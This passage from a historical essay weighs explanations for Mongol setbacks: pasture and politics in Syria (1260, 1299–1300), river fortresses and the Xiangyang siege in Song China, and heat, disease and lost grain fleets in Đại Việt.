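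Amitai-Preiss explains the size of the garrison more simply, arguing that Hülegü underestimated the Mamluks. Ketbuqa's task was to hold the conquered towns, and Hülegü seems to have intended to invade Egypt later with a larger army. He promised to make his prisoner al-Nasir Yusuf ruler of Syria once the Mongols had taken Egypt, and he wrote to Qutuz demanding that he submit or face destruction. By the spring of 1260 Egypt had been through ten years of coups, so Hülegü had some reason to expect little trouble from it that summer.

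### Möngke's death and the Golden Horde

The traditional explanation is that Hülegü left Syria because of the struggle to succeed his brother Möngke, who had died in southern China in August 1259. Timing is less of a problem here than for the claim that the Mongols left Hungary because of Ögedei's death, since news of Möngke's death had at least six months to reach Hülegü.

Smith doubts that Hülegü meant to take his army to Mongolia, because he would have had to abandon the lands he had just conquered. Hülegü stopped in Azerbaijan, which had the best pastures in the region. Berke, the khan of the Golden Horde, ruled the steppe north of the Caucasus, and his family believed that Chinggis had left Azerbaijan to them. Hülegü could rely on Möngke's protection while Möngke lived. Amitai-Preiss thinks Hülegü went to Azerbaijan because he was nervous about how Berke would react now that Möngke was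 dead.

Smith objects that Hülegü and Berke did not go to war until 1262, but Hülegü could have seen the danger earlier. His movements can't settle the question, because he would have taken the same road in the same month whether he was guarding against Berke or seeking summer pasture. Berke claimed Azerbaijan, which, together with the nearby Armenian highlands, was also where a Mongol army in the Middle East would normally spend the summer.

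If Hülegü had left Syria only for the summer, he should have come back in the autumn or the following year. He never returned, and the next full-scale invasion took place in 1281. The season explains his departure in spring very well, but it cannot explain an absence of twenty-one years. The war with the Golden Horde is a much better explanation for that. Abaqa wrote to the Mamluk sultan in 1268 that the Mongols had not attacked because they had disagreed among themselves.

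Smith had at first dismissed the Golden Horde as a cause because it usually attacked with only about 30,000 men, while Hülegü's family had fifteen or more tumens. By 1998 he had changed his mind. Any attack on Syria needed the five or six tumens in Azerbaijan, and at least four of those had to be ready to face the Golden Horde. Some of the tumens elsewhere were busy in Anatolia, and the rest were guarding another frontier in north-eastern Iran and Afghanistan. The nearest of these were 1,500 miles and a hundred days from Aleppo.

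### The victory of 1299

The campaign of 1299–1300 is the best test of the pasture argument, because the Mongols won but still withdrew. By then Hülegü's descendants ruled Iran and Iraq as a separate state, the Ilkhanate. Civil war had immobilised the Golden Horde, and the Mongols of Central Asia, another frequent enemy, were under attack from the east. Ghazan could therefore call up 65,000 men by taking 5,000 from each of thirteen tumens, and he probably outnumbered the Mamluks by two to one.

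The army reached the area of Hama on 20 December 1299. The Mamluks surprised it at Wadi al-Khaznadar, near Homs, while the horses were grazing. The Mongols dismounted, took cover behind their ponies and shot the attackers' horses. They eventually won, and the Mamluks fled in disorder. Ghazan controlled Syria for a few months, then withdrew most of his army, as Hülegü had done forty years earlier. The troops he left behind were too few to hold the country.

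Rashid al-Din, Ghazan's chief minister, attributed the withdrawal to the approach of summer. Hetum, an Armenian ally of the Mongols, wrote that Ghazan had to respond to an attack by other Mongols on his eastern border. Smith considers this a cover story. Hetum also blamed the failure of 1303 on an attack by the Central Asian ruler Qaidu, who by then had been dead for over a year. That does not prove his earlier explanation false, but Ghazan sent armies back to Syria in 1300–01 and 1302–03, which would have been strange if his eastern frontier had been in serious danger.

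The supplies are even stronger evidence. Ghazan's men brought food for six months, enough to last until April, so the army must have planned before it had fought anyone to leave in spring. Smith estimates that the grass near Hama would have lasted until June, so starving horses did not force the army to leave. Its commanders had limited the length of the campaign because they knew what a Syrian summer would be like.

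Amitai-Preiss points out that apart from one large raid through Palestine, Ghazan did not use the grazing on the coast, in Lebanon or in the Jordan valley. Using it would have been a good way to stay longer if the Mamluks had no longer been able to fight, but much of their army had escaped, and Ghazan would have had to scatter his own troops within its reach. Smith's argument about dispersal works well here, but less well for 1260, when Hülegü faced no large enemy army and could have spread more men across the country.

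The argument does not fully explain the Mongols' other defeats. In 1281 they brought 40,000 to 50,000 men and fought near the Orontes in mid-autumn, with water close by. They lost because their right wing chased the Mamluk left too far from the battlefield and because their young commander was hurt. Grass and water played no part in the defeat, except perhaps by limiting the size of the Mongol army.

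### Did a volcano help the Mongols and then defeat them?

Di Cosmo and colleagues add a change in the weather to the ordinary Syrian summer. In about 1257 the volcano Samalas, on the Indonesian island of Lombok, erupted. Judging by the sulphur in polar ice, this was probably the largest eruption of the past 2,500 years. Large eruptions put sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight and cools the ground for a year or more. Di Cosmo and colleagues propose that this affected the Syrian campaign in three steps:

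1. In 1258 and 1259 it was colder and wetter than usual in the Middle East. Cold slowed the Mongols in the mountains, but extra moisture made the dry steppe of Syria greener.
2. This allowed Hülegü to invade with more horses than the country could normally feed, and they overgrazed it.
3. In the summer of 1260 warm, dry weather returned. The pasture could not recover, most of the army had to leave, and the remainder was too weak to stop the Mamluks.

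Some written evidence fits the first step. Several sources mention famine in 1259 and 1260, and the Georgians rebelled against Mongol taxes in 1259. At Mayyafariqin, a fortress in what is now south-eastern Turkey, cold and a shortage of supplies killed many of the besiegers' horses, though it isn't clear whether this happened in the winter of 1258–59 or 1259–60. Parts of the country east of the Euphrates seem to have been especially green in the autumn of 1259.

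There are no tree rings from Syria for these years. The temperature records from the Pyrenees, the Alps and the Altai, and another that combines sites across Eurasia, all show a very cold summer in 1258. Temperatures in the Pyrenees and the Alps were almost back to normal in 1259. The five moisture records, from Morocco, Greece and Turkey, together indicate wetter growing seasons from 1259 to 1261. That fits the second step but not the third, because Syria is supposed to have dried out during one of those summers. The wet years were also well within the normal range for the century.

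To fill the gap, Di Cosmo and colleagues used climate models, which calculate how the atmosphere would respond to such an eruption. One simulation shows up to 7°C of cooling in the winter of 1258–59 and a wetter Middle East from the autumn of 1258 to the spring of 1260. Three runs of a second model also show cooling, but their rainfall patterns are less clear. Climate models are generally poor at predicting where rain falls, and none can reproduce the weather of a particular year, because much of it is due to chance. Di Cosmo and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their conclusion a hypothesis.

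Even if the simulated weather is right, a dry summer in 1260 could not have caused Hülegü's withdrawal, because he left in March or April. The grass in Syria when he left had grown in the winter rains of 1259–60, which were above average in the model that best supports the hypothesis. He may have expected a dry summer, but anyone who knew Syria would have expected one every year.

The campaign of 1299 also shows that the eruption is not needed to explain Hülegü's campaign. Ghazan invaded forty years later with slightly more horses, and he too arrived in winter and left in spring. Nobody has suggested that an eruption improved the pasture for him. The ordinary Syrian climate therefore explains both campaigns better than an unusual event before one of them. Samalas may still have made Hülegü's winter easier, and the cold may have been one reason his army stayed in Azerbaijan for so long beforehand.

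### How the Mamluks turned the summer into a frontier

The Mongols' need to leave each spring mattered mainly because the Mamluks could attack the troops who stayed. The Mamluks could do this because they fed their horses on fodder, as Egypt had little pasture. Fodder was expensive, and most men had only one horse, but Smith thinks it weighed around 1,000 pounds, against 600 for a Mongol pony, and could carry a rider in armour. Smith also notes that armies that depended on fodder needed slow ox-wagons. But they could campaign in late summer, when there was little grass. The battle of Ain Jalut took place in September, while Hülegü's main army was far to the north-east.

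Smith also thinks the Mamluks were much better soldiers, man for man. A Mongol archer shot at a gallop, needed about four seconds between arrows, and had to come within some thirty yards to shoot accurately. A trained Mamluk on a standing horse could shoot three arrows in a second and a half and was accurate to seventy-five yards. If this is right, the Mongols needed a far larger army than the Mamluks to win, and Syria could not feed an army that large through the summer.

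Amitai-Preiss doubts that the difference was so great. Only the sultan's own mamluks received the best training, and at Ain Jalut Qutuz had been sultan for less than a year. Many of the other soldiers were Kurds, refugees or even Mongol deserters. Baybars, who murdered Qutuz soon after the battle and took his throne, seems to have agreed. According to an official who was with him, Baybars forbade celebrations after he beat a Mongol force in Anatolia in 1277. He said he had once thought that 10,000 of his horsemen could defeat 30,000 Mongols, but 7,000 Mongols had almost been too much for his whole army.

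Numbers probably mattered more than archery. The Mamluks had about 10,000 cavalry in 1250 and not many more in 1260. Under Baybars the army grew to 30,000 or perhaps 40,000, so by 1281 it could fight a full invasion force and not just a garrison. Most of the new slave-soldiers were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The Golden Horde let merchants sell them to Egypt. It was also the Ilkhanate's enemy to the north, and kept the Ilkhanate's best troops away from Syria.

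The Mamluks also learned to use the Mongols' seasonal movements, though Smith suspects they misunderstood these movements at first. In 1261 Baybars let the caliph he had installed in Cairo invade Iraq with only about 400 men, perhaps because his spies had found no Mongols there. The Mongols were probably away at their summer pastures. They came back in the autumn, and 5,000 of them destroyed the caliph's army. In later years Baybars attacked the crusaders and the Armenians, who were allies of the Mongols, in spring and summer, when the Mongols were in the highlands and could not easily help.

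He strengthened two fortresses on the Euphrates, al-Bira and al-Rahba. An invading army could ride past them, but Smith thinks their garrisons threatened the slow flocks and families that would have come down to winter on the plains nearby. The Mamluks also sent men to burn the grass on the Mongol side of the border. It is not clear whether the fires ever delayed an invasion. If Smith is right, the Mamluks were trying to keep the Mongols from living close enough to Syria to reach it quickly.

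The Mongols last tried to take Syria in 1312, and they made peace with the Mamluks in 1323. Amitai-Preiss attributes the Mamluks' success to their larger army, Baybars's leadership, their morale, the wars among the Mongols and the Mongols' failure to form an alliance with the West. Smith accepts most of these causes but doesn't think they are enough to explain the Mamluks' success without the lack of pasture and water. The Mongols' withdrawal in 1300 supports his view, because the Mamluk army had lost and the Golden Horde was no threat that year.

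## Rivers, fortresses and summer disease in southern Song China

Southern China suited cavalry even less than Syria, where the Mongols never found a way to keep a large mounted army through the summer. They eventually won in southern China by relying on infantry, ships and siege engineers. Their opponent, the Southern Song dynasty, had ruled only the southern half of China since losing the north to the Jin in 1127. The Mongols destroyed the Jin in 1234, went to war with the Song the next year, and finished conquering them in 1279.

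### Rice fields, warships and heat

Much of northern China is a fairly open plain, where cavalry could move freely. A 2020 episode of the history podcast Kings and Generals describes thick forest, mountains, rivers and canals further south, with rice paddies on the open land. Riders could not gallop across a flooded paddy, and the farms left little grass for spare horses. Without enough pasture, an army had to live on grain and fodder from the villages.

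The summers were hot and humid, and disease spread among men and horses. The Mongols could avoid the worst of this by campaigning in winter, but not if a siege lasted into summer.

Sieges dragged on partly because the Song could supply their cities by river. *From hinterland granary fort to frontier mountain fortress* (Huang and Feng, 2024) cites a report from 1136 in which officials in Sichuan, the large basin on the upper Yangzi, told the emperor that moving grain by road cost about three times as much as moving it by water. A typical grain ship there carried 300 piculs, or roughly 18 tonnes. A dozen such ships could therefore hold one day's feed for a tumen's ponies, which would take 300 to 470 ox-carts to carry.

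River transport depended on the season, however. The Jialing, the main supply river in Sichuan, rose in spring and summer and fell in autumn and winter, when loaded ships could not get upstream. The Mongols also preferred to fight in those colder months, so a garrison on the upper river needed enough grain in store to last until spring.

The Song had a regular army of at least 700,000 men and a large navy, but very few horses. Hanson (2004), in *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch'eng and the Song military*, estimates that their cavalry had about two horses for every ten men. Song infantry trained to fight horsemen with massed crossbows and long two-handed swords, and could sometimes beat them. But an army on foot could rarely catch a Mongol force that chose to retreat, so the Mongols usually came back another year after a defeat.

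### Yu Jie's mountain fortresses

Mountains did not protect Sichuan at first. In the twelfth century the Song had kept nearly 100,000 troops along the Qinling range, on the northern edge of the Sichuan basin. The Mongols broke this line in 1236 and took more than 60 per cent of the cities behind it, which were poorly fortified and had too few soldiers.

In 1242 the court put Yu Jie in charge of Sichuan. He had commanded naval forces further down the Yangzi, and he decided to defend the rivers and give up the flat land. From 1243 he moved local governments and garrisons from the cities on the plain to fortresses on steep hills, mostly beside rivers. The system eventually had more than eighty fortifications.

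Diaoyu, the most famous of them, stood on a peninsula where three rivers met, 87 km up the Jialing from the Yangzi. The Song had used the site for decades as a depot for grain going up the Jialing to the northern frontier, and as a stop for horses shipped east along the Yangzi. The fortress covered 7.7 km² and housed more than 4,600 soldiers and many civilians. It occupied the flat top of a hill with cliffs 30 to 50 metres high, so the builders did not need tall walls. They put the gates in ravines and on ridges, where attackers had to climb narrow roads under fire from platforms on either side.

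The hilltop had room for ponds and storehouses, so the garrison could outlast a besieger without outside help. Long walls ran down the slopes to docks on the river. When lookouts saw the enemy coming, soldiers could go down behind these walls to the warships and fight on the water. To starve the fortress, a besieger would have had to control the rivers as well as surround the hill.

Huang and Feng show that this worked better in some places than others. At Yunding, another of Yu's fortresses, the river was 500 metres below the summit, too far for walls to reach it. The garrison came from the old mountain frontier, had no naval support, and often ignored Yu's orders. Yu was dismissed because of a dispute with its general, and died in 1253. The fortresses remained after his death, and the commander at Diaoyu added the eastern part of the hill to its defences in about 1254.

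### Möngke's siege of Diaoyu

According to Kings and Generals, Möngke spent most of his reign preparing to conquer the Song. In 1258 and 1259 he attacked from three directions. He led the army in Sichuan himself and sent Kublai towards the middle Yangzi. Uriyangkhadai, Sübe'etei's son, led a third force from the south-west. He had already conquered Dali, in modern Yunnan, and invaded Đại Việt.

Möngke quickly took many towns in Sichuan and began to besiege Diaoyu in February 1259. Another part of his army occupied Fuzhou, on the Yangzi below Chongqing, and cut Sichuan off from the rest of the Song state. In *Military families and the Southern Song court*, Fang (2003) describes how the general Lü Wende brought a fleet up the Yangzi to break this blockade. Lü defeated the Mongols at Fuzhou in the fifth month of the Chinese year, roughly June, and reached Chongqing.

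The Mongols assaulted Diaoyu repeatedly and failed each time. A stone from a Song catapult killed Wang Dechen, one of their leading generals. In the seventh month Möngke gave up on taking the fortress and decided to attack Chongqing with most of his army, but he died before he could do so. Huang and Feng say the siege lasted four months, although six months passed between February and Möngke's death in August.

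### How did Möngke die?

Persian accounts attribute Möngke's death to an infectious disease such as dysentery or cholera. Some Chinese accounts say a stone or crossbow bolt from the fortress fatally wounded him, and Bar Hebraeus also says he died of an arrow wound. Lumen Learning, a teaching site, dates the death to 11 August and notes that no record confirms the cause.

The Song could take credit for killing a great khan if Möngke died of a wound, and Persian historians who worked for his relatives had reason to prefer illness as the cause. Disease seems more likely, because Chinese sources also mention an epidemic in the Mongol camp and the army had stayed in Sichuan into the hottest part of the year. Möngke could also have been wounded and then fallen ill.

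If Möngke died of disease, the climate of southern China did more damage to the Mongols in 1259 than any Song army. But the fortress at Diaoyu also mattered, since he was still there in August only because it had not fallen in the spring. His assaults had failed, but his army was still strong enough to march on Chongqing, and it left Sichuan because he had died. Huang and Feng therefore go too far when they write that Song troops defeated him and so brought about his death.

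### Kublai crosses the Yangzi

Kublai kept going after his brother's death. In the ninth month of 1259 he crossed the Yangzi and besieged Ezhou, now part of Wuhan. Lü Wende took his fleet more than 1,000 km back down the river from Chongqing and broke through the Mongol blockade in the eleventh month. Fang thinks Kublai then withdrew partly because he doubted he could win and partly because he worried about the succession. Jia Sidao, the Song minister who commanded the defence, claimed a great victory, but Hanson says he had killed fewer than 200 Mongols.

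The Mongols crossed the Yangzi even before they had much of a navy. The river helped the Song more as a transport route than as a barrier. Lü Wende fought at Fuzhou and Ezhou within about six months, and moving a relief army and its supplies that far overland in the same time would have been very difficult. To stop the Song from sending relief by water, the Mongols had to control the river themselves.

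Huang and Feng date the real growth of the Mongol navy to 1261. The Mongols built some of their ships and captured others. They captured more than 100 ships in a battle near Diaoyu in 1265, according to Military Wiki.

### The blockade of Xiangyang and Fancheng

Kublai fought his younger brother Ariq Böke for the throne from 1260 to 1264. When he turned back to the Song, he stopped trying to conquer Sichuan first. In 1267 he decided to attack Xiangyang and Fancheng, twin cities on opposite banks of the Han River. The Han flows into the Yangzi at Hankow, so whoever held the two cities controlled the best water route from northern China into the Song heartland.

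Aju, Uriyangkhadai's son, commanded the siege with Liu Zheng, a Song general who had defected. Fang writes that Liu changed sides because of a quarrel with Lü Wende. They surrounded Xiangyang in 1268. The city had a strong wall and a deep moat, and a floating bridge linked it to Fancheng. Xiangyang supposedly had enough grain for ten years, though it was short of salt and clothing. Aju saw that he would lose too many men in an assault and decided to starve both cities, but Song ships kept arriving with supplies.

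Aju told Kublai that his troops were mostly cavalry and not well suited to the siege. Kublai sent him several thousand northern Chinese soldiers, nearly all infantry, whose commander began to build 500 river junks and train crews for them. Estimates of the fleet at its largest are as high as 5,000 ships. The besiegers also built two forts downstream, where relief fleets had to pass, and later planned a rampart between them. Another 20,000 troops joined the siege. The besiegers also tried to dam the river so that the defenders could not use the bridge.

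The table gives the main events in Hanson's account, with the date of the final surrender added.

| Date | Event | Recorded Song losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 1269 | A fleet of 3,000 junks attacks one of the downstream forts | 50 junks captured |
| March 1270 | 10,000 men try to break out of Xiangyang | Heavy |
| October 1270 | A relief fleet fails to get through | 2,000 men, 30 boats |
| August 1271 | Another relief attempt fails | 2,000 men |
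| September 1272 | 3,000 men break through to the city; the Mongols later stop them from getting out | Both commanders and most of the force |
| Early 1273 | Fancheng falls | Not given |
| 14 March 1273 | Xiangyang surrenders | – |

Some of these numbers are doubtful. The fleet of 3,000 junks seems too large for a battle in which the Song lost only 50, and Hanson found no record of what happened to the others. The often repeated figure of 8,000 defenders cannot be right if 10,000 men tried to break out in 1270.

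Even so, the losses in the relief attempts look small. The Song lost at most about 7,000 men, or 1 per cent of their army, in the three attempts from 1270 to 1272. The forts and the Mongol fleet may have made it pointless to send more, since a large fleet on a river cannot spread out around an obstacle. Politics may also have held the Song back. Some sources claim that Jia Sidao, who by then dominated the court, kept the emperor ignorant of the siege.

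In the last successful relief attempt, the Song got men into Xiangyang but could not bring them out. When the survivors tried to leave by boat at night, the Mongols burned straw along the banks to light the river and captured many of them. By then the Mongols had largely taken away the Song's main advantage, the ability to move soldiers and supplies by water.

The Mongols had also kept an army outside the cities through four summers. The heat must have caused some illness, but it did not force them to leave. This makes the epidemic in Möngke's camp look less like an unavoidable result of campaigning in southern China in summer. Northern Chinese infantry did much of the siege work at Xiangyang, and they did not need to take hundreds of thousands of horses to cooler pastures.

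### Engineers from the Middle East

The Mongols broke the deadlock with the counterweight trebuchet, a stone-thrower with a beam that turned on a raised axle. The beam had a heavy weight on its short end and a sling on its long end. When the crew released it, the falling weight swung the long end up and the sling threw the stone. Older Chinese machines used teams of men pulling ropes, which limited how heavy a stone they could throw.

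Henry Yule, a nineteenth-century editor of Marco Polo, collected the different accounts of how this weapon reached China in notes now online at the Digital Silk Road Project. In the Chinese version, a Uighur general at the siege suggested in 1271 that Kublai send for engineers from the west. Kublai asked his nephew Abaqa, in Iran, who sent two men by the post relay. According to Yule, they demonstrated their machine before Kublai and received military rank. They were at Xiangyang by late 1272, so the weapon reached the front within about two years of the first request.

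Hanson calls the engineers Isma'il of Hilla and Ala al-Din of Mosul, while Yule thinks they more probably came from Herat and Mayyafariqin. Persian writers name other men, and Marco Polo's book credits Venetians. In all these accounts, foreigners built the machines. Polo's claim is the weakest, because he did not reach Kublai's court until after the siege.

One manuscript of Polo's book claims the Mongols and Chinese had no stone-throwers before this. Yule rejects the claim because Chinggis already had a chief engineer and reportedly ten thousand men to work his machines. The new trebuchets mattered because they threw stones of about 75 kg further than the cities' weapons could shoot.

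The Mongols used the siege engines on Fancheng first, and it fell within days. They then moved them across the river to the south-east corner of Xiangyang. Lü Wenhuan, the commander there and a relative of Lü Wende, held out a while longer, but surrendered after Kublai offered to let him govern the city under Mongol rule.

The trebuchets ended the siege, but they might have achieved less in 1268, before the defenders had spent more than four years cut off from regular supplies and seen several relief attempts fail. Huang and Feng also point out that these weapons threatened walled cities on flat ground much more than the cliff-top fortresses in Sichuan. Kublai got more from them because he had shifted his attack from the fortresses to the cities.

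### Down the Yangzi

The fall of Xiangyang opened the river route to the south. According to HistoryNet, Kublai ordered 2,000 more ships in 1273, with 50,000 sailors and marines. The Mongol cavalry now had a fleet to bring its food and keep Song ships away.

The general Bayan began the new campaign in 1274 and reached Hankow in January 1275. Yule lists the cities that surrendered after that, beginning with Wuhu and Taiping in April and continuing with Zhenjiang and Nanjing. Bayan covered the roughly 600 km by river from Hankow to Wuhu in about three months. That is about 4 miles a day, no faster than Hülegü's march to Baghdad. But Hülegü's average included long rests in friendly territory, while Bayan was advancing through enemy defences.

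Many Song commanders did not fight. Fang explains that Lü Wende had filled important frontier posts with his relatives, and that the Lüs surrendered together after resisting the Mongols for more than twenty years. He thinks their surrender directly caused the fall of the dynasty. Defectors brought soldiers and ships to the Mongols, knew the defences ahead, and showed other officers that Kublai would let them keep their rank.

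The Song court surrendered early in 1276 at Hangzhou, then called Linan, a city of more than a million people that Bayan had reached about a year after Hankow. Loyal officials escaped south with two young princes and kept up the resistance that Jay-Preston dates to 1276–79. On 19 March 1279 the Mongol fleet, under the Chinese general Zhang Hongfan, destroyed the Song fleet at Yamen, on the coast west of the Pearl River, and the last Song emperor, still a child, drowned.

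### How much of the delay was due to terrain?

The conquest took forty-four years, but the Mongols were not trying to conquer the south for all of that time.

| Period | Years | Main Mongol activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1235–51 | 16 | Raids, mostly for plunder |
| 1251–58 | 7 | Preparations and new strongholds on Song territory |
| 1258–60 | 2 | Invasion from three directions |
| 1260–64 | 4 | Civil war between Kublai and Ariq Böke |
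| 1264–68 | 4 | Fighting on the frontier and preparations for Xiangyang |
| 1268–73 | 5 | Siege of Xiangyang and Fancheng |
| 1273–76 | 3 | Expansion of the fleet and advance to Hangzhou |
| 1276–79 | 3 | War against the remaining loyalists |

The Mongols spent only about thirteen years on full-scale attempts to conquer southern Song China. Huang and Feng date their shift from yearly plunder to holding land to 1251, so the sixteen years before that are weak evidence of how hard the country was to conquer. Difficult terrain may still have been one reason the Mongols were content to raid.

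The civil war directly delayed the conquest by four years. The full delay may have been longer, because Möngke's death and the dispute that followed ended a large invasion that had already crossed the Yangzi. But Kublai had failed to keep Lü Wende's fleet out of Ezhou, and without a better navy he would probably have had to withdraw eventually even if Möngke had lived.

The effect of Song wealth is harder to separate from that of terrain, because the rivers helped trade and taxation as well as defence. The conquest of the Jin, a rough comparison, took twenty-three years (1211 to 1234), although northern China suited cavalry better and had no barrier like the Yangzi. Mongol campaigns elsewhere also interrupted that war. A rich Chinese state with many walled cities could therefore take decades to conquer even on open ground, and terrain probably explains only part of the extra time the Song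 survived.

Davis's *The reign of Tu-tsung (1264–1274) and his successors to 1279* describes the late Song state as close to bankruptcy after six decades of war, with extravagant emperors and quarrelling officials. The court also distrusted its generals. Civil officials controlled most senior military posts and had executed some commanders who showed them too little respect. This helps explain the quick surrenders of 1275, since officers had less reason to die for a court that might turn on them.

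The clearest evidence that terrain needed organised defenders is that the same terrain produced different results at different times. Most of Sichuan's cities fell in 1236, but Möngke could not take Diaoyu after Yu Jie had put garrisons, stores and docks on the region's hills. Lü Wende travelled along the Yangzi to relieve Ezhou in 1259, and Bayan used the river to supply his Mongol army in 1274. Diaoyu's garrison held out until 1279, three years after the court at Hangzhou surrendered.

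## Heat, disease and lost supplies in Đại Việt

The Mongols learned to feed an army by boat in southern China, but failed when they tried to do the same further south, in Đại Việt. They invaded the kingdom in 1257–58, 1285 and 1287–88. Each time they captured the capital, Thăng Long (now Hanoi), and left it within about four months.

The Trần court soon abandoned the capital and escaped down the Red River by boat. Others who could leave also fled, taking or hiding their rice. The invaders were left with a city that had no ruler to surrender it and too little food for a long stay. To find grain, they had to send small parties into a delta full of rivers, where Vietnamese boats moved faster than they did.

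A Mongol army that came in winter also had until about May to beat an enemy who could usually avoid fighting it. Most of the year's rain falls between May and October, when it is very hot. As in southern China, the heat brought disease, and horses weakened on wet ground and unfamiliar fodder. Damp could also soften the glue in the Mongols' bows of horn, wood and sinew, though the complaints in accounts of these wars are about sick men and useless cavalry rather than bows.

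| Invasion | Thăng Long captured | Departure from the capital | Reasons in the *Yuan shi* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1257–58 | January 1258 | After nine days | Heat |
| 1285 | February 1285 | About June | Growing resistance, exhaustion, rain and sickness |
| 1287–88 | About the start of February 1288 | March | No food stores, missing grain ships, approaching heat |

Scholars compiled the *Yuan shi* around 1370 from Mongol court records. The main Vietnamese chronicle, *Đại Việt sử ký toàn thư*, dates from the fifteenth century but draws on older histories. Writers on both sides had reason to flatter their own.

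### Nine days in January 1258

The first invasion grew out of the war against the Song. Uriyangkhadai wanted to cross Đại Việt to get from Yunnan to southern China, and in 1257 he sent three envoys to the Trần court, which jailed them. He then marched down the Red River with a fairly small army, which modern estimates put at 13,000 to 30,000 men, most of them from Yunnan.

The Trần army met Uriyangkhadai at a river junction north-west of the capital with war elephants, which frightened the Mongol horses. His son Aju had archers shoot at the elephants' feet until the animals ran wild. The Mongols won, but according to Vu (2017) in *The Mongol Navy*, the victory achieved little because the emperor, Trần Thái Tông, escaped by water. Uriyangkhadai had planned to seize the Vietnamese boats first, but his men attacked the Vietnamese troops as soon as they had crossed the river themselves.

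In Thăng Long the Mongols found their envoys tied up, one of them dying, and killed the people who had stayed behind. They began to leave after nine days, because of the heat according to the *Yuan shi*, and because many soldiers unused to the climate had fallen ill according to the Vietnamese chronicle. Vu accepts both reasons and thinks the horses suffered too, since the city had little fodder and Mongol horses did badly on rice and rice straw. However, much of her evidence about horses comes from southern China or from the nineteenth century.

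Heat is an unlikely reason for the Mongols to have left in January, the coolest month in Hanoi, averaging about 17°C, with the summer rains more than three months away. The soldiers may well have been ill, because disease had been killing Mongol troops in Yunnan for years. But they were a small army in a looted city, with the enemy intact downstream, and had good reasons to leave regardless of the weather. On 29 January the emperor returned upriver and retook the capital without much opposition. The retreating Mongols were too weak to loot, and local people mockingly called them "the Buddhist enemies".

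Vu calls this the first Mongol defeat anywhere in the world, but the Mongols had failed before, for example in their attacks on Baghdad in the 1230s. The campaign did fail, since Uriyangkhadai had to return to Yunnan and find another route to the Song. Afterwards the Trần agreed to send Möngke tribute every three years.

### Supply posts and summer rain in 1285

Besides tribute, Kublai demanded that the Trần ruler come to his court in person, send hostages, register his population, supply troops, pay taxes and accept a Mongol overseer. For more than twenty years the Trần answered with gifts and excuses. Kublai also wanted a port in Champa, a group of kingdoms on the coast south of Đại Việt, because ships sailing between China and the Middle East stopped there.

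His general Sodu landed in Champa with about 10,000 men and took its capital in February 1283. A month later he was asking for help. The Cham king had withdrawn into the hills, and his forces were ambushing Sodu's men in the jungle. The Yuan assembled 15,000 soldiers to rescue him, but they deserted on the way. Sodu eventually moved north, built a camp and set his troops to growing rice.

The Trần refused to let another army cross their country to reach him, and in January 1285 Kublai's son Toghan invaded. The size of his army is very uncertain. Vu cites the Vietnamese chronicle for 50,000 men gathering for the invasion, while Weapons and Warfare gives Toghan 500,000. The exactly tenfold difference suggests a mistake in converting the unit of 10,000 in which Chinese and Vietnamese writers counted soldiers. The larger figure is not believable, because the army had to eat in the Red River delta.

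Toghan had prepared for the conditions better than Uriyangkhadai. He brought Chinese doctors and set up supply posts about 15 km apart between the border and Thăng Long (now Hanoi), with posts for horses every 30 km. The border is only about 150 km from the city, so ten or eleven supply posts would have covered a single road, though Vu repeats a claim that there were hundreds. Even ten posts needed guards, and Trần Hưng Đạo, the prince who commanded the Vietnamese forces, ordered the private armies of the royal estates to attack behind the advancing troops and break the line of posts.

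This did not save the capital, Thăng Long, which Toghan entered in February after winning a series of battles. He ordered Sodu to march north to trap the court between two armies. The plan nearly worked. Emperor Trần Nhân Tông had already asked his commander whether he should surrender, and during the spring several members of the royal family surrendered, including a senior prince, Trần Ích Tắc.

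The emperor kept moving by boat. According to the *Yuan shi*, Toghan's men found notices that forbade surrender and ordered every district to fight to the death or, if it was too weak, to escape into the hills and marshes. The notices are good evidence that withdrawal was a policy and not just a flight that historians later presented as strategy.

By early summer Toghan's commanders were complaining that the Vietnamese army kept growing despite its defeats, that their own men were exhausted, and that Mongol cavalry could not use its skills there. Heavy rain and sickness made matters worse. The army abandoned the capital and retreated to China under attack, and Vietnamese forces killed Sodu in late June. The climate probably did much more harm in 1285 than in 1258, because this time the army was still in the delta when the rains came. It had stayed that long because it could not catch the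 emperor.

### The grain fleet of 1287–88

According to doc.surf's *Mongol invasions of Vietnam*, Kublai launched a third invasion in 1287 to replace Trần Nhân Tông with the defector Trần Ích Tắc. Modern accounts put the force at about 70,000 regular soldiers, 21,000 auxiliaries and 500 ships. It entered Đại Việt around the end of the year, with the cool, dry months ahead.

The Yuan also now planned to supply the army by sea instead of from posts along a road. They loaded 170,000 piculs of grain, at roughly 60 kg each, onto a separate fleet under Zhang Wenhu. If each soldier ate a kilogram a day, the cargo could have fed 91,000 men for about 112 days, not counting the horses or the ships' crews.

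Zhang's slow, heavy ships needed an escort, but the warfleet under the Yuan admiral Omar went ahead without them. It defeated the Vietnamese commander Trần Khánh Dư near Vân Đồn, a trading port among the islands off the north-eastern coast, and sailed on up the rivers to meet Toghan. Trần Khánh Dư regrouped and waited for Zhang's ships.

The Vietnamese chronicle and the *Yuan shi* disagree about how much the Vietnamese commander gained. In the Vietnamese account, he captured more grain and weapons than anyone could count. In the *Yuan shi*, Zhang fought thirty Vietnamese ships on about equal terms, then met many more. His own ships could not move, so he threw his rice into the sea and fled to Hainan. Contrary winds had kept other parts of the grain fleet from getting through. The Yuan lost 220 men, 11 ships and about 14,300 piculs of grain.

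| Grain, according to the *Yuan shi* | Piculs | Days of food for 91,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded onto the supply fleet | 170,000 | 112 |
| Lost on the voyage | 14,300 | 9 |
| Captured by Omar in Đại Việt | 40,000 | 26 |

By these figures, the Yuan lost less than a tenth of the cargo, though officials had reason to play down the disaster and the true loss may have been larger. None of the grain reached Toghan, so it made little difference to him whether it had sunk or was safe in Hainan. Trần Khánh Dư needed only to keep the ships from arriving, and the wind kept some of them away.

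In *Defeating the fleet of Kublai Khan*, Staniforth, Kimura and Le treat the fighting near Vân Đồn as a separate naval battle. The Institute of Nautical Archaeology's *Battle of Bach Dang Research Project* places the old port on the island of Quan Lạn. A team searched a nearby channel with sonar and a magnetometer, which can detect buried iron. Strong currents have probably changed the shape of the island and its surroundings, making the battle site harder to locate.

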